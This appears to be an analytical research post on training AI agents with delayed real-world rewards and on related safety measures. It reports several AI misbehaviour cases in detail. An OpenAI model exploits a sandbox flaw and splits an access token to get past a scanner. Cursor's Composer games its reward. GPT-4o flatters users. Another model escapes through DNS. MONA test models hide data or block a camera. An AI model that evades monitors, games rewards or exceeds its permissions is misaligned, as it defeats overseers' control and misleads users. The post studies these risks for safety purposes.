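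The first solution is to compress the context, so that an agent can work past its limit by summarising its context whenever it fills up and continuing from the summary. Ross Taylor gave his talk with Chengxi Taylor, his co-founder at General Reasoning, the London company that built KellyBench. To illustrate how much context a long task can need, she estimates that proving Fermat's Last Theorem took tens or hundreds of billions of tokens' worth of reading, notes and thought, which is at least 10,000 times the size of a million-token context window. She proposes training the summaries by reinforcement learning too. If the agent leaves out a fact it later needs, and the task fails, training makes that kind of summary less likely.

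*CompactionRL* (2026) tested this idea. It gave the summaries and the agent's actions the same task reward, and improved results on two sets of software and command-line tasks without enlarging the context window. Training also made the summaries more detailed. But the gains didn't consistently carry over to tasks where the model worked in one unbroken context. Summarising also splits an attempt into several texts, and the method for passing credit back across them is approximate. Lambert's first obstacle is smaller than in 2025, but it remains.

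*Pausing and resuming.* Attempts vary greatly in length, so a few slow ones can hold up an entire update. K3's developers wait only until a set fraction of the attempts has finished. If the fraction is 80% and there are 100 attempts, the last 20 pause once 80 are done, then resume after the developers update the model's weights. Several versions of the model may therefore contribute to one attempt. GLM-5's system also lets training and attempts run at the same time. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reduces the time a task takes by having several agents work on different parts of it in parallel.

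Chengxi Taylor says that in her company's experience, an attempt can normally be up to eight updates out of date. If an attempt takes weeks, the developer either exceeds that limit or leaves expensive chips idle.

The limit changes the earlier calculation for a good starting model that needs 76 updates. With month-long attempts, the developer can start a new group about every four days, and the run takes around ten months. With year-long attempts, the developer can start a new group only every 46 days, so the run takes more than ten years. The earlier figure of 2.4 years assumed a new group every week, which would leave each result 52 updates out of date. The limit of eight updates is one company's rule of thumb, and better methods could raise it, but it gives some support to Shah's prediction that episodes will get no longer than a week or a month.

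Chengxi Taylor also suggests training on a critic's estimates before an attempt ends. This keeps the chips in use, but it trains the model on the critic's errors too, and Liu and colleagues found that critics are least accurate far from the end of a task.

### Two hours for two weeks' work

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. These horizons have grown quickly. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. By May, its tracker listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

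Those numbers are very uncertain. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so they can't establish how much further the newest models have got. In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered the values for some recent models by up to 20%. The January figures implied that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months.

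A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean the developer trained the model on 16-hour attempts. A model that works five times as fast as a person finishes a task that takes a person 16 hours in a little over three, and it may have learned the necessary skills from much shorter tasks. The horizon also doesn't imply any calendar delay before the score arrives.

Kimi (2026), Moonshot's launch page for K3, gives an example of how much a model's working time can differ from a person's. K3 read more than 20 astrophysics papers, wrote over 3,000 lines of code and reproduced a known set of results in about two hours. Moonshot estimates that an experienced researcher would have needed one to two weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 40 to 80 hours of work, so K3 was about 20 to 40 times as fast. Moonshot chose this demonstration, and it is probably not typical. In another, K3 spent 48 hours designing and checking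 a small computer chip without human help. Both demonstrations show what K3 could do after training, but not how long its attempts were during training.

The same caution applies to OpenAI's "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said that it had reached this goal by its own measurements. People still direct the work and set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. A developer could reach this milestone by training on tasks that take minutes, attempts that last for days, or a mixture of the two, so reaching it doesn't show which was used. Research experiments are a plausible source of longer training episodes,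 since they can take days to run and a program can often measure the result.

### What OpenAI says about its long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) is the most direct statement from a leading closed laboratory about a model built for long tasks. OpenAI says it trained the model for long-running tasks, and that the actions of such models may unfold over "hours, days, or even weeks". The model could work autonomously for very long periods and had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry.

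The post leaves out nearly everything needed to compare this training with the four conditions, including how long the training attempts lasted, where the reward came from, and whether any results came from outside a sandbox. It mentions weeks when describing how such models may be used. If OpenAI also trained on attempts that lasted weeks, it would have met the delay condition, but outsiders can't tell. The post does report that OpenAI's models were worse at remembering instructions during long attempts, so OpenAI trained this model to remember them, which kept its behaviour acceptable for longer.

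K3 provides some indirect evidence that closed laboratories could have made their models as good as they were at the time without secretly training on real-world results. When Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, it scored 57.1 on the firm Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, according to codepointer, compared with 59.9 for Claude Fable 5, the best model at the time. As far as the published accounts show, K3's training relied on sandboxes, answer keys and judges. The comparison predates OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and it can't rule out that some laboratory is trying training on real-world results anyway.

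Long attempts seem to cause problems even when rewards don't depend on slow real-world outcomes. Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, and attributes this to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks. OpenAI's model was similarly persistent in an internal test. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to submit them to GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results to GitHub, where earlier models had given up.

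In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the computer that ran the evaluation. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. This is the kind of short-term cheating Shah expects, since the benefit would have come as soon as the evaluation ended. Neither incident is evidence that the model had a goal months away. But people outside OpenAI don't know what it rewarded, so they can't say whether the training encouraged this persistence directly or whether it came with greater ability.

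OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the incidents, and added a monitor that reviews an entire attempt instead of single actions. It says that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This resembles the start of the process Christiano described, in which problems that people discover late go back into training, but OpenAI doesn't say that it trained on the incidents themselves. The tests also measure behaviour in recreations of the incidents, not in the original situations. Still, real events determined what OpenAI tried to improve, and it could use them without running any long training attempts.

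Christiano worries that such corrections favour models whose misbehaviour nobody finds. OpenAI tested its monitor by replaying situations in which the model had already misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more than the old safeguards, and OpenAI judged all the incidents the monitor missed to be low in severity. But replaying known incidents can't measure how often the model misbehaves without anyone noticing. One detail of the split-token case is reassuring, because the model told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was splitting the token to get past the scanner.

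## Where systems already learn from real-world results

Public accounts of how companies train their leading models describe sandboxes, answer keys and judges. But some companies also adjust a model's weights based on what people do with it after release, mostly using reactions that arrive within seconds or hours. The clearest exception is a Spotify podcast recommender, which learned from what listeners did over the following 60 days.

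### Programmers as the source of reward

Cursor makes a code editor with AI models built in. One of them, Tab, runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and it may suggest an edit that the programmer can accept by pressing a key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of its reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

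$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. (The real reward also takes into account things like the size of the suggestion.)

Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next update, and Tab receives 25 to 33 million requests in that time. By comparison, the imaginary training run with 500 updates used 1,024 attempts per update.

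The trained model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, but programmers accept a 28% larger share of them, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changes. If programmers accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions from the old model, they would accept about 303 of the new model's 790 and reject 487 instead of 700. The model seems mostly to have learned when to suggest nothing, which is useful but fairly little to learn from so much data.

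Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, using Tab as an example, that every successful product of this kind has had to learn the same thing from millions of users, because models need too many examples for a single session to improve their weights. Cursor is exploring versions of its coding agent for particular organisations, which would test his claim.

That agent, Composer, carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains it on live use. The editor records how users respond to the agent's work. The team gathers billions of tokens of these interactions, converts the responses into rewards, and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests whether the update has made anything worse, and releases the new version if the results are good. The whole cycle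 takes about five hours, so 500 updates would take about three and a half months.

In a live comparison, the trained agent's code stayed in users' projects 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the agent's response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor didn't publish the number of users, the length of the test or a margin of error, so it is hard to know how reliable these figures are. It also didn't say how long an edit had to survive to count. An edit that a programmer keeps for an hour probably made a good first impression, but one that is still there a month later probably worked. A developer that used month-long survival as the reward would meet all four conditions for real-world outcome training.

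Cursor has good reasons to keep the delay short for now. Jackson and colleagues say the reward is noisy, so each update needs a lot of data, and they want that data to come from the current version of the model. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the computing company Fireworks describe further drawbacks of learning from real users. Expensive chips sit idle while the team waits for users. The model also gets only one attempt at a real user's task, whereas in a simulation it can attempt the same task 16 or even 128 times. Without a group average for comparison, the developer can't easily tell whether the agent did well or the task was easy.

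Cursor teaches the model to reason and use tools in simulated environments before training it on live use in the editor, because a failed attempt in simulation wastes some computation rather than a customer's time. Cassano also points out that people won't use a bad model, so they won't give it any feedback to learn from. Dzhulgakov calls the live stage a "cherry on top", though Cassano hopes it will come to contribute much more.

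Patel expects live learning to have a much larger role than this by the end of 2027. But Cursor is paying for live learning even though it already has plenty of simulated tasks. Jackson and colleagues say this is because they can simulate a user's computer quite accurately, but not the user. Cassano adds that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulation, and then tries tricks that might raise its reward there.

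### How Composer gamed its users' feedback

Reward hacking also occurred in live training. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Cursor fixed this by scoring invalid calls as bad results. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Edits would have become much rarer if the team hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

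Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users notice when their work isn't done, so each attempt to cheat alerts developers to a problem.

The two incidents only partly support this. Users presumably noticed when Composer failed after a broken tool call, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so their annoyance never affected the training. Cursor's monitoring revealed the problem with the clarifying questions. Real users are a better check than an answer key only if their reactions affect the reward, and Composer exploited cases where they didn't.

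Composer's users usually respond within an hour. Cursor expects them to check in less often as agents take on longer tasks in the background, perhaps every few hours or less often. Cursor would then get fewer scores, but each would be more informative because the user would be judging a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. Cassano says Cursor is now shortening its training cycle to keep training stable, but will have to lengthen it again as tasks grow. Cursor is therefore moving towards training on later results, though it is still far from waiting weeks for them.

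### Clicks and compliments

Meta has published a better-documented test of a language model trained on a commercial result. The company offers Facebook advertisers a tool that writes new versions of their ads. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model behind this tool on people's clicks.

They started with old ads that advertisers had run in several versions, with the same picture and audience but different text. From versions with at least 2,000 views each, they built about 7 million pairs in which one text had a higher click-through rate than the other. They trained a second model to predict the winner of each pair, then used its score as the reward for the model that writes the ads. On new pairs, the scoring model was right only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

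Even this weak score was useful. For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta gave 34,849 American advertisers either the new model or one trained only to imitate well-written ads. The share of ad views that led to a click was roughly 3.3% with the new model and 3.1% with the other, a relative gain of 6.7%, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1% to about 13%. Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, which suggests they liked its writing.

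Advertisers want sales more than clicks, but Jiang and colleagues used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. At a click rate of 3.1%, 2,000 views produce about 62 clicks. If one click in 50 led to a purchase, those views would produce about one purchase, which is almost useless for comparing two texts. They didn't report whether sales rose. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a system that serves billions of people a day. The paper treats conversions (actions such as purchases) as a proxy for people's long-run engagement. So one team can use a result as a quick substitute for a slower one, even if that result is too slow or too rare for another team to train on.

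Jiang and colleagues also saw the writing get worse when they trained for too long. The predicted click rate kept rising, but the ads became repetitive or irrelevant because the ad-writing model was exploiting errors in the scoring model. They stopped training early, with help from a second scoring model and some human judges. They trained the model only once, on old data, and didn't feed the results of the new ads back into it, though they suggest doing so. Advertisers also had to choose each AI-written text before it was shown to anyone else, so a bad attempt did very little harm.

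In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, using an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies. The new version flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. In an account published that May, the company attributed the problem to several changes, including the new reward, that had each looked beneficial. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that the ratings had probably made things worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

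OpenAI's tests before the release had missed the problem. The automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. A trial of whether users liked the model probably could not have caught the flattery, because users like flattery, at least for a while.

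OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone might enjoy praise for a bad business plan and regret it three months later. A company that wants to correct for this has a reason to give later reactions more weight, much as Christiano expected companies to do after they discover tampering. The episode is decent evidence that quick ratings can mislead, though OpenAI said the ratings were only part of the cause.

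### Rewards for coming back

Companies that recommend videos and music have been working on slower results than clicks for years.

*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo et al., 2023) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. Eight existing models predict how a user will respond to each video, for example whether they will watch to the end, comment or follow its maker. The reinforcement learning policy chooses how much weight to give each prediction, and the app shows the six videos with the highest combined scores. When the user leaves, the system measures how long they take to come back, and training adjusts the policy to shorten that time. The result usually arrives after several hours but can take days.

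The system also takes later visits into account, with a discount factor of 0.95 per visit. This gives it a horizon of about 20 visits, or roughly a week for someone who opens the app three times a day. A critic estimates the later gaps between visits, as in the Q-learning methods that Park studied, so the system can be scored without waiting a week. In a simulator built from real user records, people returned after 1.96 days on average with a basic version that considered several visits ahead, compared with 2.00 days for one that considered only the next visit. Further refinements reduced the average to 1.89 days.

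Even a delay of hours left the scores out of date, so Cai and colleagues had to give less weight to choices that the current policy would be unlikely to make. In a live test against a simpler way of searching for good weights, their method's advantage grew for about 100 days before levelling off. By then, people opened the app 0.45% more often, and 0.2% more people used it each day. On an app of that size, even these small gains represent a lot of people.

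A company can train a system on a result that takes an hour and then watch the product for four months to see whether it worked, so a long test like this one doesn't imply a long wait for rewards in training. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a test of another system on more than 20 million users of the live-streaming service Kwai from July to October 2024. *AURO* (2023) reports a two-week test of a third recommender trained to bring users back, measured by the average rate at which people returned over seven days. Neither the length of these tests nor the seven-day measure shows how long training had to wait for a score.

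### Sixty days of listening

At Spotify, the reward itself covered two months. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, wanted to recommend podcasts that would become a habit. The company's existing system recommended the show that a user was most likely to try. They multiplied that probability by an estimate of how much listening would follow:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{listens today}) \times (1 + \text{expected days of listening over the next 60}).$$

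Suppose a user has a 10% chance of trying a celebrity interview show and would return to it on two more days. The show's score is 0.10 × 3 = 0.3. The user has a 6% chance of trying a history series but would return to it on nine more days, so its score is 0.06 × 10 = 0.6. The old system would recommend the interview show, and the new one would recommend the history series.

To estimate the second part, Maystre and colleagues found people who had discovered each show more than 60 days earlier and counted the days those people returned to it. They fitted a set of numbers for each show to predict this count from a listener's tastes. They describe the whole procedure as one round of reinforcement learning, in which the developer estimates how each choice turns out under the current system and then switches to the choices that turn out best.

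This meets all four conditions. The score comes from real people's behaviour, measures a result, takes two months to arrive, and determines the model's weights. I count it even though the trained part only predicts and the choice follows a fixed formula, because the weights still determine which podcast people see, and Spotify fitted them to two-month results in order to increase those results.

The new system also increased podcast listening. In a one-week test across 12 markets, each user got a single recommendation from the old system or the new one, and Spotify then followed their listening for 60 days. Among users for whom the choice of system made a difference, the new one produced 81% more minutes of listening to the recommended show, although fewer people tried it. In a nine-week test with a whole row of recommendations, total podcast listening in the eighth week was 1.7% higher with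 the new system.

Spotify didn't have to wait during training because the 60 days had already passed for earlier listeners. A new show has no earlier listeners, so the company later developed the method in *Impatient Bandits*, which combines early signs of a two-month result. Spotify's applications of the method used more than 50 of these signs.

Maystre and colleagues also found an important limit for training on profit. They asked how much data they would need to learn from a broader result, a user's total podcast listening over 60 days. Even with 2.56 million samples, they couldn't tell the old system's recommendations from the new one's by this measure, though other tests had shown the new ones were much better. One recommendation has a tiny effect on two months of listening, and everything else in the user's life adds noise. They compare the problem to measuring how a single unhealthy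 meal affects lifetime health.

Their own method gave an estimate with a standard error more than 350 times smaller. They achieved this by counting only how much people listened to the recommended show and assuming that a recommendation doesn't affect how much they listen to other shows. The data needed for a given precision grows with the square of the standard error, so the broad measure would require over 120,000 times as much data to be equally precise.

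A company's annual profit resembles total listening much more than listening to one show. Most single decisions change it only slightly, and a decision about one product may affect the others. The listening result is probably the best practical evidence for the sceptics' worry about credit assignment, because the team had millions of users, randomised data and a real effect to find. In the nine-week test, however, the same broad measure did show a benefit when the new system made recommendations repeatedly. A developer may therefore be able to tell that one policy for running shops earns more than another without being able to tell which decisions made the difference.

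### Practice with real objects

Robots can sometimes learn a task from surprisingly few real attempts. This matters because each attempt takes up a real machine, so they can't collect millions. In a 2025 *Science Robotics* paper, Jianlan Luo and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reported training robot arms on tasks such as inserting a memory module into a computer's motherboard. After 1 to 2.5 hours of real practice on a task, the robots succeeded nearly every time. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as robots that had only imitated people, and finished 1.8 times as fast.

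If an attempt and the reset after it take 30 seconds, a robot can make 240 attempts in two hours, whereas Tab handles 400 million requests a day. The robots needed so little practice because people first demonstrated the task and then took over when the robots went wrong, and because the training method reused old attempts. An automatic check also told the robot almost at once whether it had succeeded. An agent learning to run a company would have none of these aids except demonstrations, and Reed doubts that good ones exist for most kinds of work.

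### What makes the waiting affordable

The cases differ more than the usual picture of fast and plentiful feedback suggests.

| System | Delay before the score | Amount of experience | Usual cost of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Seconds | 400 million requests a day | An ignored suggestion |
| Cursor Composer | Usually under an hour | Billions of tokens per update | Some of a programmer's time |
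| Meta's ad text | Seconds for a click, all in old records | 7 million pairs | An ignored ad |
| GPT-4o's user ratings | Usually soon after the reply | Not published | A bad answer, occasionally a harmful one |
| Kuaishou's videos | Hours to days | A billion-scale app | A user who comes back later |
| Spotify's podcasts | 60 days, all in old records | About 7,000 past listeners for a typical show | An unwanted podcast |
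| Robot arms | Seconds | 1 to 2.5 hours per task | A part to put back |

Spotify trained on slow results and the robots learned from few attempts, but the only feature that all the systems share is that a single failure usually does very little harm. That doesn't make mistakes entirely safe. One flattering reply from GPT-4o does little harm to most people, but the update gave the same fault to everyone who used the model, including people making serious decisions. Cursor runs the same risk every five hours, so it tests each version before release.

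Spotify's success suggests that a long delay is manageable when a company can learn from many separate attempts that have already finished. Annual subscriptions are a good candidate for this approach. A software company with a million customers could train a model on the offers it made last year, preferably with some of them chosen at random, to make the kinds of offers that led to renewals. Checking the new model properly would take another year, but the company would not have to wait that long before each update. A developer training a model to run whole companies would have neither many cheap attempts nor an archive of randomised ones.

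Published cases are a biased sample. Companies tend to write about projects that worked, and a laboratory training on commercial results that take a long time to arrive might well not disclose it. The absence of a public example is therefore only moderate evidence that nobody has tried this.

The cases also don't test Cohen's argument about danger, which concerns agents that have both a wide choice of actions and a reward that depends on distant results. Spotify's system can only choose a podcast from a list, and Kuaishou's can only set eight numbers, so neither has much opportunity to interfere with how its developers measure success. Composer can write code and run commands, and it soon learned to exploit the way Cursor collected its data, but its reward arrives within hours.

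## Whether safety, law and competition will hold developers back

The companies that already learn from real results mostly do so where a single failure does little harm. A model that ran companies could do much more damage, so safety concerns might keep developers from training one on real results even if the training worked.

### Failures that land on other people

Reinforcement learning needs failures to compare with successes, so a developer can't limit training to attempts that are certain to succeed. A failure in a sandbox wastes some computation, but a failed attempt at running a real shop may leave suppliers unpaid or permanently expose customers' addresses.

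Running so many attempts also makes rare accidents more likely. Suppose one attempt in a million seriously harms somebody outside the business. Over the 512,000 attempts in the earlier example, the chance of at least one accident is about 40%. If the risk is one in 10,000, the developer should expect about 51 accidents. Human managers may be no more careful, but responsibility for their mistakes is spread across thousands of firms, whereas a single developer would be responsible for all of these accidents.

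Developers can reduce harm by limiting what the system can do, as Meta did by letting advertisers choose each AI-written text. A monitor could also block a dangerous action and give the attempt a bad score, so that the model learns from the failure without anyone being harmed. But this works only if the danger is visible at the time. A monitor wouldn't catch a contract that looks sensible when signed but ruins a supplier months later, and such delayed effects are the main reason to train on long-run results.

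Still, companies run dangerous trials when the product is valuable enough. Drug companies test medicines on people, and car companies test self-driving cars on public roads. The risk of harming others makes real-world outcome training more expensive and gives regulators a reason to supervise it, but doesn't rule it out.

### What the laboratories stopped in 2026

In 2026, AI agents at at least two leading companies accessed external systems without permission during training or testing. The companies' responses are the best evidence so far of how much they will give up for safety.

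On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI later said in *Path to Astra* that the large run restarted on 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

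On 20 September an OpenAI model found a way out of its closed training environment through a mistake in the settings of DNS, the system that turns web names into numerical addresses. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced ("frontier") models and set teams of agents to look for other weaknesses. The pause lasted no more than 11 days. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said it had resumed frontier reinforcement learning on 1 October, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives the same date.

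According to the August post, these pauses caused OpenAI "great cost and delays to frontier research", and the new monitoring uses an estimated 20% as much computation as the model activity it watches. But a similar monitoring overhead wouldn't discourage anyone from training a model to run shops, since the shops would cost far more than the computation.

The longer-lasting change is a limit on models' internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company's frontier models train with "no live internet access". They practise browsing on a stored copy of the web instead. OpenAI announced this policy in October, two weeks after Anthropic started to restrict its newest models' internet access, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). OpenAI justifies the policy by the current state of alignment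 research, monitoring and internet security, so it could relax the rule as these improve.

The rule blocks the most direct form of real-world outcome training, because a model that can't reach the internet during training can't run a real online shop. But a developer could release a model, record how its customers' businesses did over the following year, and train the next version on those records in a closed environment. Cursor already collects results from live use and then updates its model, though it waits hours instead of months. A developer could also score a sandboxed task after three weeks without breaking the rule. Both companies were trying to stop models from getting into places they shouldn't, and neither announced a limit on how late a reward may arrive or what it may measure.

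### Arguing for safety before the run

OpenAI went further than pausing on 28 September, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI calls meeting those industries' standard an aspiration, because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

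*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November the company's computer systems required every research job in which a model acts as an agent to be linked to an approved safety case. A central service checks each job's authorisation and can cut off the model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

Under the guidelines, as described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should check that their training tasks don't reward cheating, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and track how often models recognise that they are being tested. A monitor should be able to pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a model inside the company or by customers, so it is unclear how they would apply to a model that learns from its customers.

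None of this mentions long horizons, but requiring a serious safety case could still make training on yearly profits hard to approve. Reviewers can read a coding task's tests and try to cheat them before training starts. For a year of real trading, they would have to show that hiding a problem from the accountants would not be rewarded, and they can't search the whole world for ways to cheat.

Outside assessors have started to examine a similar question at OpenAI. Apollo Research is putting a team of six into the company for four months. One claim it will assess, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that training "did not incentivize subversion". METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If assessors like these expected evidence about what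 a reward encourages, developers would have a reason to avoid rewards that nobody can examine in advance.

For now, though, OpenAI decides whether its own safety cases are good enough, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. thezvi also argues that the assessments fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind its conclusions.

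Stopping a model quickly also disrupts long attempts in the real world, because a developer cannot pause a shop as it can a sandbox. If a monitor stops a model that has been running a shop for seven months, the developer must either abandon the attempt or have people run the shop, in which case the final profit partly reflects their decisions. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to set the monitor to interrupt less often.

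OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "Long-range Autonomy" as a research category, meaning an ability that might cause severe harm but doesn't yet meet the company's criteria for close tracking. The tracked categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The long-range category describes what a model can do, not how it was trained. A model could acquire that ability from short tasks, and a model trained on yearly results could still be bad at long projects.

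### A ban on long-term planners

Cohen and colleagues' proposal in *Science* targets the horizon much more directly. It would bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and governments would tightly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that a law would define these agents and use some proxy for how capable they are. Governments could relax it once researchers knew how to make such agents safe.

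He wants a ban because he doesn't think safety tests can work on agents this capable. Testers can't give an agent a real chance to take over, since it might succeed. They could give it a fake one, but an agent that recognises the fake has a strong reason to behave well until its release. Even hundreds of papers showing that the method works on weaker agents wouldn't apply to the first agent that recognised it. Under OpenAI's guidelines, developers should address this problem by setting thresholds for test awareness that would block a run, but these protect people only if developers can detect the awareness.

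A legal definition based on long-term planning would be difficult to apply. If Christiano is right that a short extra round of training could give a capable model long-term goals, a regulator who checked only the length of training episodes would miss that model. A rule covering every system trained on delayed real-world rewards would include Spotify's podcast recommender, which is harmless. The capability threshold is meant to exclude systems like that, so the proposal depends heavily on finding a good measure of capability. Cohen concedes that the law would sometimes stop safe systems.

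No law in force in California or the European Union restricts training based on its horizon or the source of its reward. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with the main rules in both places, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU's AI Act. Both laws identify the most powerful models largely by the amount of computation used to train them. California's threshold is $10^{26}$ operations, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above $10^{25}$. Developers of the largest models must assess severe risks and report serious incidents. These thresholds could exclude a small model rewarded for profits over five years but include a large model trained only on ten-minute coding tasks.

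The EU comes closest to regulating the reward. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document what the model is designed to optimise for. Officials could therefore learn that a developer had trained a model with profit as the reward, but the requirement would not forbid it.

Lawsuits may have more effect on training in the real world. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general called the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", as ITPro reports. If courts make developers pay for harm their models do to outsiders during training, each failed real-world attempt becomes more expensive. Such rulings would discourage reckless trials of any length, but would do less to prevent harm that people discover too late to trace to the training.

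### Judging long-run effects without waiting for them

Developers would find it easier to give up real-world outcome training if a safer method did nearly as well. In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed one called MONA, for "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". The agent learns to do well one step at a time, while an overseer judges each step by how useful it is likely to be in the long run.

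Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for everything that follows it. The credit for step $t$ is

$$r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\gamma^2 r_{t+2}+\dots,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that step and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. MONA replaces all the later terms with the overseer's approval of the action, $A(s_t,a_t)$, so the credit is only

$$r_t+A(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ is the action. The approval may depend on a forecast of the future, but it doesn't depend on what the agent goes on to do.

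Suppose deleting an error log in February raises the chance of a good annual result by 20 percentage points. If a good result earns a reward of 1 and there is no discounting, ordinary training gives the deletion an average advantage of 0.2, even if nobody finds out. Under MONA, the reward for the deletion is the overseer's rating of it, which is probably very low. The overseer only has to withhold approval from steps whose purpose it can't see, so it doesn't need to recognise the whole scheme.

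Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three small settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training rewarded the model when the program passed, and it learned to write easy tests. Under MONA, a judge scored the tests before the program was written, so the model gained nothing from making them easy to pass.

Another model summarised loan applications and then decided whether to grant the loans. The reward favoured decisions that depended on the applicant's nationality, which the summary wasn't supposed to reveal. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its summaries so that it could use it when deciding, but with MONA it didn't. In the third setting, a simulated agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in more boxes, while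 the agent trained with MONA pushed in one box and stopped.

Ordinary training earned higher measured rewards in these settings, but MONA did better at what the researchers wanted. This is good evidence that the method removes the incentive to set up a cheat over several steps. It is weaker evidence about running a business, because the two language-model tasks had only two steps each and the box task used a small grid. MONA also doesn't prevent an agent from cheating within a single step, for example by writing a plan that impresses the overseer but doesn't work.

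MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn a good strategy if the overseer doesn't see why its early steps are useful, and this is the kind of strategy Silver and Sutton want systems to find. But MONA doesn't need to wait for the final result, so a developer could train on a year-long plan in an afternoon if it had an overseer good enough to judge the steps. That makes it commercially attractive for work that experts can assess in advance. It is least attractive where even experts don't know what will work, which is where Patel and Reed think real results are most needed.

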